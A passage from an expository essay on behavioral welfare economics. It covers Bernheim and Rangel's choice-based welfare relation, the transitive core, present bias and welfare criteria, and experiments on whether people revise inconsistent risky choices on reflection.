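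A harder test is to predict choices that the analyst left out when constructing P*. When Bouacida and Martin left out one of the eleven sets of plans, P* allowed the students' actual choices 91 percent of the time, and the index fell to 0.38. When they left out one month of groceries, P* allowed the actual basket only 69 percent of the time, and the index fell to 0.61. In the other 31 percent of cases, a planner relying on the remaining 119 months would have concluded that the person could have afforded a better basket, even though the contradictions affected very few pairs of baskets.

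### Cycles in P* and the transitive core

For 19 percent of the people in the grocery data, P* itself contained a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel's proof that P* has no cycles requires a choice from every finite set of options, but a shopper's records cover only the sets she could afford.

| Month | Price of cheese | Price of pizza | Price of ham | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | Cheese |
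| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | Pizza |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | Ham |

In the first month she chooses cheese over pizza and can't afford ham. In the second she chooses pizza over ham, and in the third ham over cheese. No two purchases directly contradict each other, so P* ranks cheese above pizza, pizza above ham and ham above cheese.

Bouacida and Martin compare P* with a more cautious relation, which Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, designed for choices that contain cycles. Start with the ordinary revealed preferences. The transitive core keeps a preference for x over y only if it passes two checks against every third option z:

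- if the person prefers z to x, she also prefers z to y;
- if she prefers y to z, she also prefers x to z.

Suppose someone choosing between pairs of ten numbered prizes always takes the higher number, except that she takes prize 1 over prize 10. Each of her 45 choices is then part of a cycle, so dropping every choice that is in a cycle would leave nothing. P* keeps all 45 and has cycles, because it drops a ranking only when another choice directly contradicts it. The transitive core keeps the 28 rankings among prizes 2 to 9 and leaves prizes 1 and 10 unranked. For instance, it drops prize 5 over prize 1 because she prefers 1 to 10 but doesn't prefer 5 to 10.

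Nishimura proved that the transitive core is the only rule that meets six conditions. Two of them are that the rule never adds a preference the choices did not reveal and that it keeps every preference that is not part of a cycle. The proof requires a choice from every pair, which the grocery data do not quite provide. The table gives Bouacida and Martin's results for people with cycles.

| | Plans, P* | Plans, transitive core | Groceries, P* | Groceries, transitive core |
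|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked | 80% | 76% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Optima per choice set | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Selten's index | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Highest possible index | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Index for random choices | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| People for whom the relation has cycles | 0% | 0% | 19% | 0% |

The transitive core removed every cycle from the grocery data while losing less than one percent of the pairs. It also predicted omitted months better than P*, with an index of 0.72 rather than 0.61. It looks like the better choice for groceries, even though Nishimura's theorem doesn't strictly apply. For the payment plans, where P* cannot have cycles, the only difference is that the transitive core ranks slightly fewer pairs.

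### Whether a model of the chooser would rank more

The critics' alternative also leaves preferences undetermined. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) compares three models using the earlier example of a person who chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}. In the first model, the person makes a shortlist by one criterion and picks from it by another. In the other two, she overlooks some of the options and picks her favorite from the rest. These two models differ in which options she can overlook. The first model can explain the four choices in 12 ways, the second in 11 and the third in 6.

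These explanations can disagree about whether a is the best option for her or the worst. In one, she likes a best, then b, then c, and chose c from {a, c} because she overlooked a. In another, she likes b best and a least, and chose a from the larger set because she noticed nothing else. P* makes a the only optimum in that set, so following it would give her the option she likes least if the second explanation is right.

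Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014), in *Introduction*, report that Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge that different models can fit the same choices and that a single model can have several interpretations or specifications. Manzini and Mariotti would use other evidence, such as survey answers and physiological measurements, to choose among them. Akgün and Gerasimou instead favor explanations that depart as little as possible from rational choice. When they applied the models to inconsistent choosers in two experiments, this rule often eliminated thousands of candidate explanations for choices among four options and hundreds of thousands for choices among five, but it often left more than one.

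But P* can also be wrong about the pairs it ranks, which is more serious than coarseness. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone whose true ranking could be c, a, b, d. She reports it once with the neighbors a and b swapped, and once with the whole order reversed. Both reports put b above a, so P* does too. Rubinstein and Salant assume that a person who reverses two options also reverses everything between them, and prove that every true ranking consistent with both reports then puts a above b. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, notes that P* can also mislead when people overlook options, but that the correct ranking from a model of limited attention may be incomplete too.

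### Inconsistency without a deliberate frame

Bouacida and Martin's results weaken the claim that P* is usually too coarse, but they provide little evidence about framing. The inconsistencies arose as the available plans, prices and budgets changed, and nobody deliberately presented the same options in different ways. Bouacida and Martin suspect that frames affected choices anyway, since a student may favor the plan at the top of a list and a shopper may buy more when hungry. They included every choice in the domain, but their data do not show which frame affected which choice.

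Many framing effects would also be invisible in the grocery data. Bouacida and Martin combined about 330,000 different products into six categories, so if attractive packaging led someone to buy a different yogurt of the same size, her recorded basket would not change. Anchors like those Ariely and colleagues used could change what she paid for particular products without producing a visible contradiction.

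Some of the unranked pairs may be ties, in which case an adviser loses nothing by recommending either option. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* allows only strict preferences, so a student who likes two plans equally and picks each once looks inconsistent. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment that let people select several options from the same menu, and the preferences it recovered typically included some indifference.

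For the payment plans, 80 percent is an upper limit, because offering the same sets under more frames could only have removed rankings. Some of the 48 students without cycles might have lost rankings too. Bouacida and Martin expect P* to give less guidance where someone manipulates the framing more actively. Bernheim and coauthors applied P* to pension defaults in 2015, but they assumed a particular form for workers' utility, so their results do not show how much could be ranked from the choices alone. There doesn't yet seem to be a comparable count of ranked pairs from an experiment that deliberately varied the frame.

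## Choosing now or choosing in advance: whether a cooler moment deserves more weight

An analyst who wants more rankings has to leave some frames out, and economists often propose leaving out choices made on the spot. On Sunday, a man plans to go running on Tuesday evening to feel well on Wednesday. When Tuesday evening comes, he stays on the sofa. He prefers the larger, later reward when he decides ahead, but the smaller, sooner one when the moment comes. Many economists trust the Sunday choice more. This matters for policy because arguments for mandatory retirement saving often refer to people's short-sightedness, as *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) notes.

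How often such reversals happen seems to depend on what people are choosing. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) found very little inconsistency when people chose between sums of money at different dates, and considerably more when they scheduled work. One likely reason is that people needn't spend money on the day they receive it, but they feel the effort of work as they do it.

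### The beta-delta formula

Economists usually describe this pattern with the following formula for how a person in period t values what is to come:

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here u_t is the utility she gets in period t. The factor δ expresses ordinary impatience, and she applies it once for each period of delay. The factor β applies equally to all future periods. Present bias means β is less than 1.

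Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1. Option A gives 10 units of utility in period 3, and option B gives 8 units in period 2. In period 1 both rewards are in the future, so A is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and B is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. In period 2, A is still worth 7, but B is now immediate and worth the full 8. She would commit to A if she chose in period 1 but take B if she chose in period 2, although neither reward has changed.

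The frame here is the timing of the decision. Bernheim and Rangel represent it as a decision tree, which shows what the person can decide at each date and whether she can bind herself in advance. If the analyst admits every tree, P* can't rank A and B, because the person chooses each of them in some tree where the other is available. The next table shows what happens as B's reward changes.

| Utility of B in period 2 | Choice in period 1 | Choice in period 2 | Ranking under P* |
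|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | A | A above B |
| 8 | A | B | None |
| 11 | B | B | B above A |

P* ranks A above B when B is below 7, and B above A when B is above 10. With a milder present bias of β = 0.95, the unranked range would shrink to 9.5 to 10.

### The general condition

Bernheim and Rangel prove a condition that covers any two plans, where a plan lists what the person gets in each period. They assume that she correctly foresees her own later choices, and that getting nothing in a period gives zero utility. Then

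A P* B if and only if W₁(A) > U₁(B).

U₁(B) is the value of B in period 1 according to the formula above. W₁(A) is calculated in the same way, except that β applies again for every further period of delay:

W₁ = u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃ + (βδ)³u₄ + …

In the example, W₁(A) is 0.7² × 10 = 4.9, and U₁(B) is 0.7 times B's reward, so A ranks above B if B's reward is less than 7, as in the table.

The β is repeated because one temptation can lead to another. Suppose A gives her 10 units in period 4, and B gives her 5 units in period 2. If these are the only options, she takes A, whether she chooses in period 1 or period 2. Now add an option C, which gives her 7.1 units in period 3. In period 3 she would take C, since A would be worth only 7 to her. In period 2 she foresees that waiting will get her C, which is then worth only 0.7 × 7.1 = 4.97, so she takes B for 5. Because she has chosen B with A available,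 P* no longer ranks A above B.

A long delay contains many such steps. If each period is a day and β is 0.95, P* ranks 10 units in thirty days above a reward today only if today's reward is below 2.15 units. In a direct choice, she would wait for the 10 units rather than take anything below 9.5 today. If the 10 units are a year away, the threshold under P* falls below a ten-millionth of a unit. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their relation may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about retirement. This limitation gives an analyst a strong motive to exclude some framings.

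### The case for each moment

The argument for the advance choice is that the person makes it before the temptation arises. On Sunday the man can compare the run with the sofa without feeling the pull of either. If he abandons his plans because of the sofa's pull, the Sunday choice is free of that distortion.

The argument for favoring the choice made in the moment is that people can judge a need accurately only while they feel it. On Sunday, the man can easily underestimate how much he will value a quiet evening after a long day at work. By Tuesday he knows, and the mistake may have been his plan, which reflected an overly intellectual view of how he should live.

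The second argument is easy to confuse with a point about information. If the man pulls a muscle on Monday, he has different options on Tuesday and hasn't reversed his choice between the old ones. Changes in circumstances like this could explain many real revisions, but in a field experiment in rural Malawi, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) found little evidence that household shocks explained why participants shifted money toward the present. Those who did so tended to have shown present bias in an earlier survey. Present bias therefore explains the revisions better than shocks do, though this doesn't show that the revisions were wrong.

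We can't decide between the two arguments from choices alone, as with the café's two menus. The formula doesn't help either, because a β of 0.7 predicts the same behavior whether it reflects weakness of will or a real taste for having things now.

Evidence about how a person chooses can sometimes settle whether an immediate or an advance choice should count more. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel favored advance commitments because, they argued, drug-related cues make the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction. But faulty forecasts might equally be a reason to discount an advance choice, and the argument doesn't automatically extend to a choice made by a tired man on a sofa.

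### Asking the person which choice should count

It seems natural to let the person settle the matter. An analyst could offer her a meta-choice, meaning a choice between ways of choosing, such as deciding now or later. In the example, she knows in period 1 that deciding now will get her A, worth 7, and deciding later will get her B, worth 5.6, so she prefers to decide now.

But she can only make this meta-choice in period 1 or earlier, while both ways of deciding are still open, so she makes it when the reward is still distant, just like the choice it is supposed to support. An analyst could ask her in period 2 whether she wants to stick to her plan, but that would repeat the original choice between A and B, and she would pick B. Her meta-choice also depends on how well she predicts her own preferences. If she wrongly believes in period 1 that she will still want A in period 2, she sees no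 reason to prefer deciding now.

Bernheim and Rangel point out that a meta-choice is formally another choice situation, so it can't add a ranking to P* unless the analyst excludes the choice that conflicts with it. Excluding that choice gives the meta-choice more authority than an ordinary choice, and the only choice-based reason for doing so would be a second meta-choice about whether to respect the first. The second would need a third, and so on.

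The levels also do not have to agree. Choices at one level may form a cycle, or the choice at each level may reverse the one below. In the beta-delta example the levels do agree, since the person would choose A at every level, but this is weak support for A because she makes all of these choices in advance.

### Keeping only full commitments

Another approach, which Bernheim and Rangel call the coherence criterion, is to look for groups of choices that fit together and ignore the rest. They apply it to present bias by keeping only full commitments, in which the person settles her whole plan in a single decision. All the commitments she would make in period 1 maximize one utility function, and all those she would make in period 2 maximize another. A plan she settles step by step mixes the two points of view, so the analyst excludes it.

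This still doesn't rank A and B, because she could also make a single choice between them in period 2, and would then take B. The criterion has more effect on plans that differ in period 1. Let B′ be B plus a biscuit worth 0.1 in period 1. By period 2 she has either eaten the biscuit or not, so it is too late to choose between A and B′. Only a period-1 choice can compare them, and A is then worth 7 and B′ 5.7, so A ranks above B′. For the same reason, B′ ranks above B. When all three are available, A is the only welfare optimum.

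Without the exclusion, P* would not rank A above B′. Suppose she can lock in B′ in period 1 or wait and choose between A and B in period 2. She foresees that she would take B, which is worth 5.6 to her in period 1, so she locks in B′. She chooses B′ with A available, but only because she can't commit to A.

Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version for a person who spreads a budget over her life. She can always move a little spending into or out of the first period. So for any plan other than her period-1 favorite, there is another with different first-period spending that she would prefer in period 1. Because the two plans differ in the first period, no later choice can contradict that preference. The only welfare optimum is therefore the plan she would choose in period 1.

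A person's first-period preferences decide the result because she can choose her whole plan in that period, whereas later she can choose only what remains of it. At sixty she may have strong views about what she spent at thirty, but no choice can reveal them. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion selects the plans that remain optimal under unanimity among her selves at different dates, whatever attitudes the later selves have to the past. Her first-period view takes precedence because evidence about her later views of the past is missing, and that is a poor reason to think the first view is the wisest.

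Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show how much depends on filling this gap. As a benchmark, they assume that people don't care about past consumption. They score each plan for each period's self, from 0 for the worst available plan to 1 for the best, and add up the scores. With only A and B available, this amounts to a vote, which A wins by two to one. The period 1 self favors A, and so does the period 3 self, because B's reward is already over by then. When the person divides a budget over time, the method gives later consumption more weight, because earlier selves look forward to it and later selves get nothing from past consumption. It therefore recommends consumption that rises throughout life.

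Peitler and Schlag leave open whether indifference to the past is plausible. Under the unanimity rule, it also has the odd consequence that saving everything for the last period is always optimal, even for someone with no present bias, because any other plan would leave the last self worse off.

A more basic problem with the coherence criterion is that any single choice is coherent by itself, so an analyst can always remove conflict by shrinking the domain. The choices a person makes in period 2 are as coherent as those she makes in period 1, and an analyst who kept only the period 2 choices would recommend B. Bernheim and Rangel admit that they have no general, precise way to tell when a domain has become too narrow.

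### Simple choices and frequent choices

People may process information better when a decision is simple, so an analyst could keep only single decisions between two options. P* may then contain cycles, because it is guaranteed to be free of them only when the data include choices from larger sets. Cycles don't arise under the beta-delta formula, but there the simplicity criterion gives the same welfare ranking as the coherence criterion, because choices between pairs at a given date reveal the same utility function as full commitments at that date.

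The preponderance criterion is to follow what the person usually chooses and disregard rare exceptions. It appears to favor the advance choice. If a reward will arrive on day 30, the person would judge it in advance on the 29 earlier days and be tempted by its immediate availability only on the last.

But the result depends on how the analyst counts frames. Suppose someone resolves on New Year's Day to skip dessert throughout January, but orders one every evening. Counting the dates from which she could judge each dessert favors the resolution, whereas counting the decisions she actually makes favors dessert, by 31 orders to one resolution. The analyst can also create more frames by dividing time more finely, because a single evening contains many moments at which the diner could decide.

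Even the length of the present is uncertain. In an experiment on when people choose to do work, *Temptation* (2024) compares choices about two consecutive Wednesdays made on the Monday before with choices made on the first Wednesday. It acknowledges that Monday and Wednesday of the same week may both feel fairly close, and cites a 2018 study by Ned Augenblick in which present bias over similar tasks faded quickly within three days, mostly within the first two. People choosing the evening before a task may therefore treat it as partly present and partly future.

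A better count would not solve the problem, because the rare frame may be the one where people choose well. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who usually misunderstands her options unless she hears about them in one particular way. The moment of need could be similar if people understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete.

### Treating present bias as an error

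In practice, many economists use the long-run criterion, which simply removes β from the formula:

Long-run welfare = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

In the example, this gives A 10 and B 8, so A is better. The criterion has some support from the coherence approach. In period 1, the person applies the same β to every later period, so only δ affects how she trades one later period against another. If the first period is short, the plan she would choose then is therefore close to the one that maximizes long-run welfare.

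P* and the long-run criterion can still disagree about rewards in the first period. Suppose option D gives 8 units immediately, in period 1. A is worth only 7 to her, so she never chooses it when D is available, and P* ranks D above A. The long-run criterion ranks A above D, contrary to every choice she makes between them. Its defenders can reply that she would have chosen A if asked earlier. Real people usually do have an earlier moment, and if the model began one period sooner, P* would leave A and D unranked. So the P* ranking depends partly on the period in which the analyst starts the model.

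Treating β as an error also requires a reason to think that the person is mistaken. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, distinguishes direct judgments about outcomes that people care about for their own sake from indirect judgments about how to obtain them. In his view, economists have shown that people make mistakes in their indirect judgments, but have no objective grounds for overruling a direct one. The man on the sofa makes an indirect mistake if he wrongly believes that he will run tomorrow instead. But if he knows exactly what he is giving up, an economist who calls his choice an error is only disagreeing with his direct judgment about how to spend the evening.

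Modelling the distinction doesn't settle this disagreement. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) gives a person long-run and short-run utilities, and cues such as those associated with drugs can temporarily shift weight toward the short run. A welfare criterion "may" then take the long-run utility as its standard and treat episodes under short-run control as mistakes. The word "may" is appropriate because an analyst could use the same model and take the opposite view.

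Another objection applies even to people with no present bias. Suppose β and δ are both 1, and compare a plan that gives 5 units in period 1 and 3 in period 2 with a plan that gives 4 in each. Both have a long-run welfare of 8, and the person is indifferent between them in period 1. But if she doesn't care about the past, she prefers the second plan in period 2. One self gains and no other self loses, so the second plan is better by the Pareto criterion. Peitler and Schlag use a similar argument to show that the long-run criterion violates the Pareto principle. The objection again depends on an assumption about attitudes to the past, since people who enjoy good memories might not prefer the second plan in period 2.

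### Whether people side with their plans

Supporters of the long-run criterion often say it reflects people's own standards. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a person as part far-sighted Planner and part short-sighted Doer. They point out that hardly anyone makes a New Year's resolution to smoke more cigarettes or drink more martinis, which suggests that people identify with the Planner.

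Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues looked for evidence on this question in *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (2021). They recruited 240 UK residents online and asked them how well they recognized themselves in 32 statements, half favoring self-control and half favoring spontaneity. For example, one statement described regret after ordering dessert, and another described wishing for something tastier after ordering a healthy dish. They scored the answers from 1 to 7, with high scores favoring self-control.

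On the 24 statements about everyday life, the average score was 4.17, barely above the midpoint of 4. Most people leaned toward self-control, but a substantial minority leaned toward spontaneity. Participants tended to wish they exercised more (5.16), but they did not much regret ordering desserts (2.71). They also endorsed opposing general principles. They agreed that it is important to make long-term plans and stick to them (an average of 4.90 out of 7), and that occasional treats are an important source of happiness even if they are unhealthy (5.87).

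Grubiak and colleagues also tested whether a reminder would change these views. Before answering the questions, half the participants described a memorable meal and the other half described a healthy effort that had satisfied them. The two groups' average scores over all 32 statements were nearly identical, at 4.06 and 4.08.

The sample was not representative, and the midpoint means an even balance only if the two sets of statements are equally easy to agree with. The survey also shares a limitation with meta-choices, because people answered it away from any real temptation. But if that distance favors the Planner, as the argument for advance choices assumes, the answers should have leaned toward self-control, so the support for spontaneity is more striking.

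Records of daily life suggest something similar. Grubiak and colleagues review a study by Liam Delaney and Leonhard Lades (2017), in which 142 people reconstructed the previous day and reported 2,059 desires. About 69 percent of the desires conflicted with a personal goal. People tried to resist 56 percent of these, and failed in 35 percent of the attempts. So only about a fifth of the conflicts ended in a failure of self-control, meaning that the person tried to resist and gave in. In 44 percent of the conflicts, the person didn't try to resist. An analyst who counts every departure from a goal as an error would misdescribe many of these cases.

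Even the decision to resist can depend on the frame. Grubiak and colleagues also review an earlier study by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues, in which people were more likely to resist strongly conflicting desires when others were present.

People may be stricter with others. In *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), participants decided which payment options would be open to someone else. Many removed the impatient options, even when all the payments were in the future. Present bias can't justify this, because β then applies equally to every payment and doesn't affect the choice. Someone who still prefers the smaller, sooner payment has a low δ, and that preference would count under the long-run criterion. Participants seemed to be steering others toward their own ideals of patience, rather than protecting them from temptations the participants themselves found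 hard to resist.

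## Gambles reconsidered: whether reflection settles conflicting choices

A choice made in advance may be less emotional than one made on the spot without being better thought out. An analyst who wants thoughtful choices could show a person two of her choices that conflict, invite her to think again, and count only what she chooses afterwards. Dropping her first choices may let P* rank the two options, unless she stands by both choices.

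In the early 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage found that his answers to a pair of hypothetical gambles broke one of the axioms he thought rational choices should satisfy. After rewriting the gambles in another form, he changed one answer and decided that his original one had been an error. Two later experiments tested whether other people also see their inconsistencies as errors.

### Retirement gambles in seven frames

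Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement. The choices were hypothetical, and each amount was what the student would have to spend every year from age 65. In one version, the student chose at age 35 between a safe $100,000 a year and a risky portfolio with an even chance of doing well or badly by age 50. At 50 there was a second choice:

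- if the portfolio had done well, between $150,000 for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000;
- if it had done badly, between $72,000 for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

The students met these choices in seven frames. Some frames showed single decisions, and others showed two complete plans side by side. For example, one plan gambles again at 50 only if the portfolio has done badly, and another gambles again either way. One frame drew each plan as two rounds of chance. Another showed only the final odds:

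| Plan | $225,000 | $150,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble again only after doing badly | – | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gamble again either way | 25% | – | 50% | 25% |

The odds are the same in both frames. Under expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, the choice should be the same too. But 25 percent of students chose one of these plans in the first frame and 43 percent in the second.

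After the students made all their choices, a computer showed them the pairs that conflicted. It asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations or the choices should be the same. Students could then change either choice, both or neither. If their choices formed a cycle, they could rank the plans or decline to. The computer then took them through both steps again. Two to four weeks later, 237 students came back and repeated the procedure, most of them with different amounts of money.

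These 237 students revised their choices toward consistency in 46 percent of conflicts and agreed to rank the plans in 73 percent of cycles. The next table shows how often their choices broke each of the six rules linking one frame to another, as a share of the times they could have.

| The choice should be the same... | First choices | After the second session |
|---|---|---|
| with or without a view of events that did not happen | 12.9% | 3.8% |
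| before and after learning how the portfolio has done | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| whether or not the student also makes the decision at 35 | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| step by step and between complete plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| between plans and between the gambles they amount to | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| in two rounds of chance and as final odds | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| All six rules | 22.4% | 8.4% |

The median student began with six conflicts and ended with one, and a third ended with none. Cycles fell from 38 percent of the possible number to 5 percent. Part of the improvement wore off between sessions, as the overall rate rose from 11.0 percent at the end of the first to 15.1 percent at the start of the second.

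Reflection did not make students' choices more consistent with the third rule in the table. Some students chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had themselves turned down the safe income at 35, and they still did so after reviewing the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the forgone income may have become a standard of comparison. However, their model of this effect predicts that students who had turned the income down would take more risk, and roughly as many took less risk as took more.

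Benjamin and colleagues don't report how many pairs of plans P* would rank, but their figures allow a rough estimate. In three of the frames, people chose between every pair of the five possible plans. At first, choices differed between two of these frames for 22 percent of pairs, and between one of those two and the third for 26 percent, so all three frames agreed on between 52 and 74 percent of pairs. By the end, the rates of disagreement had fallen to 8 and 9 percent, so all three agreed on between 83 and 91 percent. If the analyst may discard first choices, reflection therefore makes the ranking considerably more complete.

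Benjamin and colleagues looked among their seven frames for one in which people's first choices matched what they chose on reflection, and found none. The researchers were surprised that students did not revise toward what they had chosen in the simpler frames. On average the revisions favored the riskier option, but using a statistical model, the researchers attributed this to fewer random errors and found no systematic change in attitudes to risk.

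### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

The Cornell students never saw the rules stated. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began by asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six rules for choosing between gambles worth up to $30:

- *Irrelevant alternatives*: the gamble you choose from three is also the one you choose from a pair that includes it.
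- *Dominance*: take the gamble that gives you the better chance of winning more, whatever amount you have in mind.
- *Transitivity*: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C.
- *Independence*: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change your choice.
- *Branch independence*: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both doesn't change your choice.
- *Consistency*: if you choose A over B once, choose it every time.

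Participants could let a rule make a later choice for them or make it themselves. Either decision could affect their pay, so they had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, to see whether people would accept any rule they were offered. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85 percent of the time and the opposite rules 11 percent of the time.

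Participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the last stage, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to their choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

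| Rule | Violations | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

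Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as mistaken choices and the 13 percent as mistaken rules. When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they kept the rule 79 percent of the time if it was the standard one, but only 36 percent of the time if it was an opposite one.

More than a third of the conflicts remained, and it is hard to know why. Some participants may have thought a rule good in general but wrong for a particular gamble. Others may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, people accepted more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

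The dominance results also suggest that leaving a conflict unresolved is weak evidence of a considered preference. Ninety percent of participants accepted the dominance rule, and it is hard to see why anyone would want worse odds of winning more money. The violations probably arose because the display made the worse gamble look better line by line, yet participants corrected only 29 percent of them.

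### Pressure to look consistent

A person may revise because she has seen an error, or because an experimenter has pointed out that she contradicted herself. Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. The students changed these only 1.9 percent of the time, so the invitation alone rarely led them to revise. But they may still have revised conflicting choices in order to look consistent, since the pairs that agreed gave them no such reason to change. Benjamin and colleagues also regret some of their wording. The screen told students that they had chosen one option in the first question "but" a different one in the second, which hints at a mistake. The options also had the same letter labels in different frames, which may have suggested that the answers ought to match.

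Pressure is unlikely to explain everything. Benjamin and colleagues review an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, who let people revise risky choices without mentioning any conflict. Consistency with expected utility still rose from 0.68 to 0.76 on an index where 1 is perfect. The improvement was much smaller, though participants could revise only some of their choices.

Nielsen and Rehbeck used the opposite rules to guard against pressure on participants. This worked fairly well in the laboratory but less well in an online experiment with 500 participants, which tested only the independence rule and its opposite. People who broke the independence rule changed their choices to fit it 31 percent of the time and dropped the rule 24 percent of the time. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31 and 22 percent. If people are as willing to fit their choices to a perverse rule as to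 a sensible one, their revisions are weak evidence of the merits of either. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that online participants paid less attention.

Participants with below-average scores on a test of whether people check their first intuitions were more likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule (36 percent) than to drop the rule (17 percent). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If careful thought made the rule more appealing, one would expect the reverse.

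*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the laboratory data by comparing each rule with its opposite. It found convincing evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The evidence on consistency is thin, because participants who had accepted the opposite rule broke that opposite rule only seven times. The paper's new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the original findings on irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller.

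### When breaking a rule seems reasonable

A bare statement of a rule makes the case for it obvious and gives no hint of the case against. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the experiment to give the other side a better hearing. They removed the opposite rules, which may have made the standard ones look good by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". Participants reviewed all their choices, including those that broke no rule. The display also showed what both gambles would pay in the same event, as in this example:

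| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and the second only 38 percent. The dominance rule therefore favors the first. But in the last column, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and learns that the second would have paid €30. A person who expects to regret this might prefer the second gamble after thinking carefully about both.

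Herweg and colleagues tested four rules with 237 participants in Bonn. Acceptance ranged from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent for branch independence. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit one of these descriptions, 70 percent were intentional. Dominance was the only rule for which mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

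This nearly reverses Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion, but much of the difference arises because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had accepted a rule at the outset. When Herweg and colleagues did the same with their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 13 percent for dominance and 43 percent for transitivity. Both counts are biased. The narrower one leaves out people who rejected the rule from the start, while the broader one counts a person as breaking a rule intentionally if she declined it because she likes to make her own choices, broke it by accident, and then clicked through the review without changing anything.

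### The reflective setting as a frame

A review screen is itself a frame, and different ways of making people reflect lead to different choices. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants arguments for and against the independence rule. The participants found the argument against it more compelling. But when Nielsen and Rehbeck showed laboratory participants the rule without arguments, 83 percent accepted it.

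Showing two frames together doesn't cancel them out either. In two older experiments that Benjamin and colleagues review, people read about a risky choice in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. The share who took the risk after reading both descriptions fell between the shares for each description alone. One of the researchers, James Druckman, thought the combined version revealed preferences free of any frame. But Barbara McNeil and colleagues thought the data can't show what someone really prefers if she chooses differently under the two descriptions.

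People who reflect on the same choice on two different days can also reach different answers. Among the Cornell students who faced the same amounts in both sessions, final choices in the second session matched those in the first 78 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for first choices. Benjamin and colleagues reasonably see this as a sign that students were moving toward stable preferences. But in the other 22 percent of cases, the students' two reconsidered choices conflicted. An analyst who counts both must leave those options unranked, and asking the student which day to trust would restart the regress of meta-choices. In some of these cases, however, the student may have been indifferent between the options.

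### Whether there is a preference to recover

Benjamin and colleagues justify their method by assuming that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer with full deliberation and no errors of thought. They acknowledge that moving partway toward this ideal is not always an improvement, though they saw no sign of this problem in their sessions.

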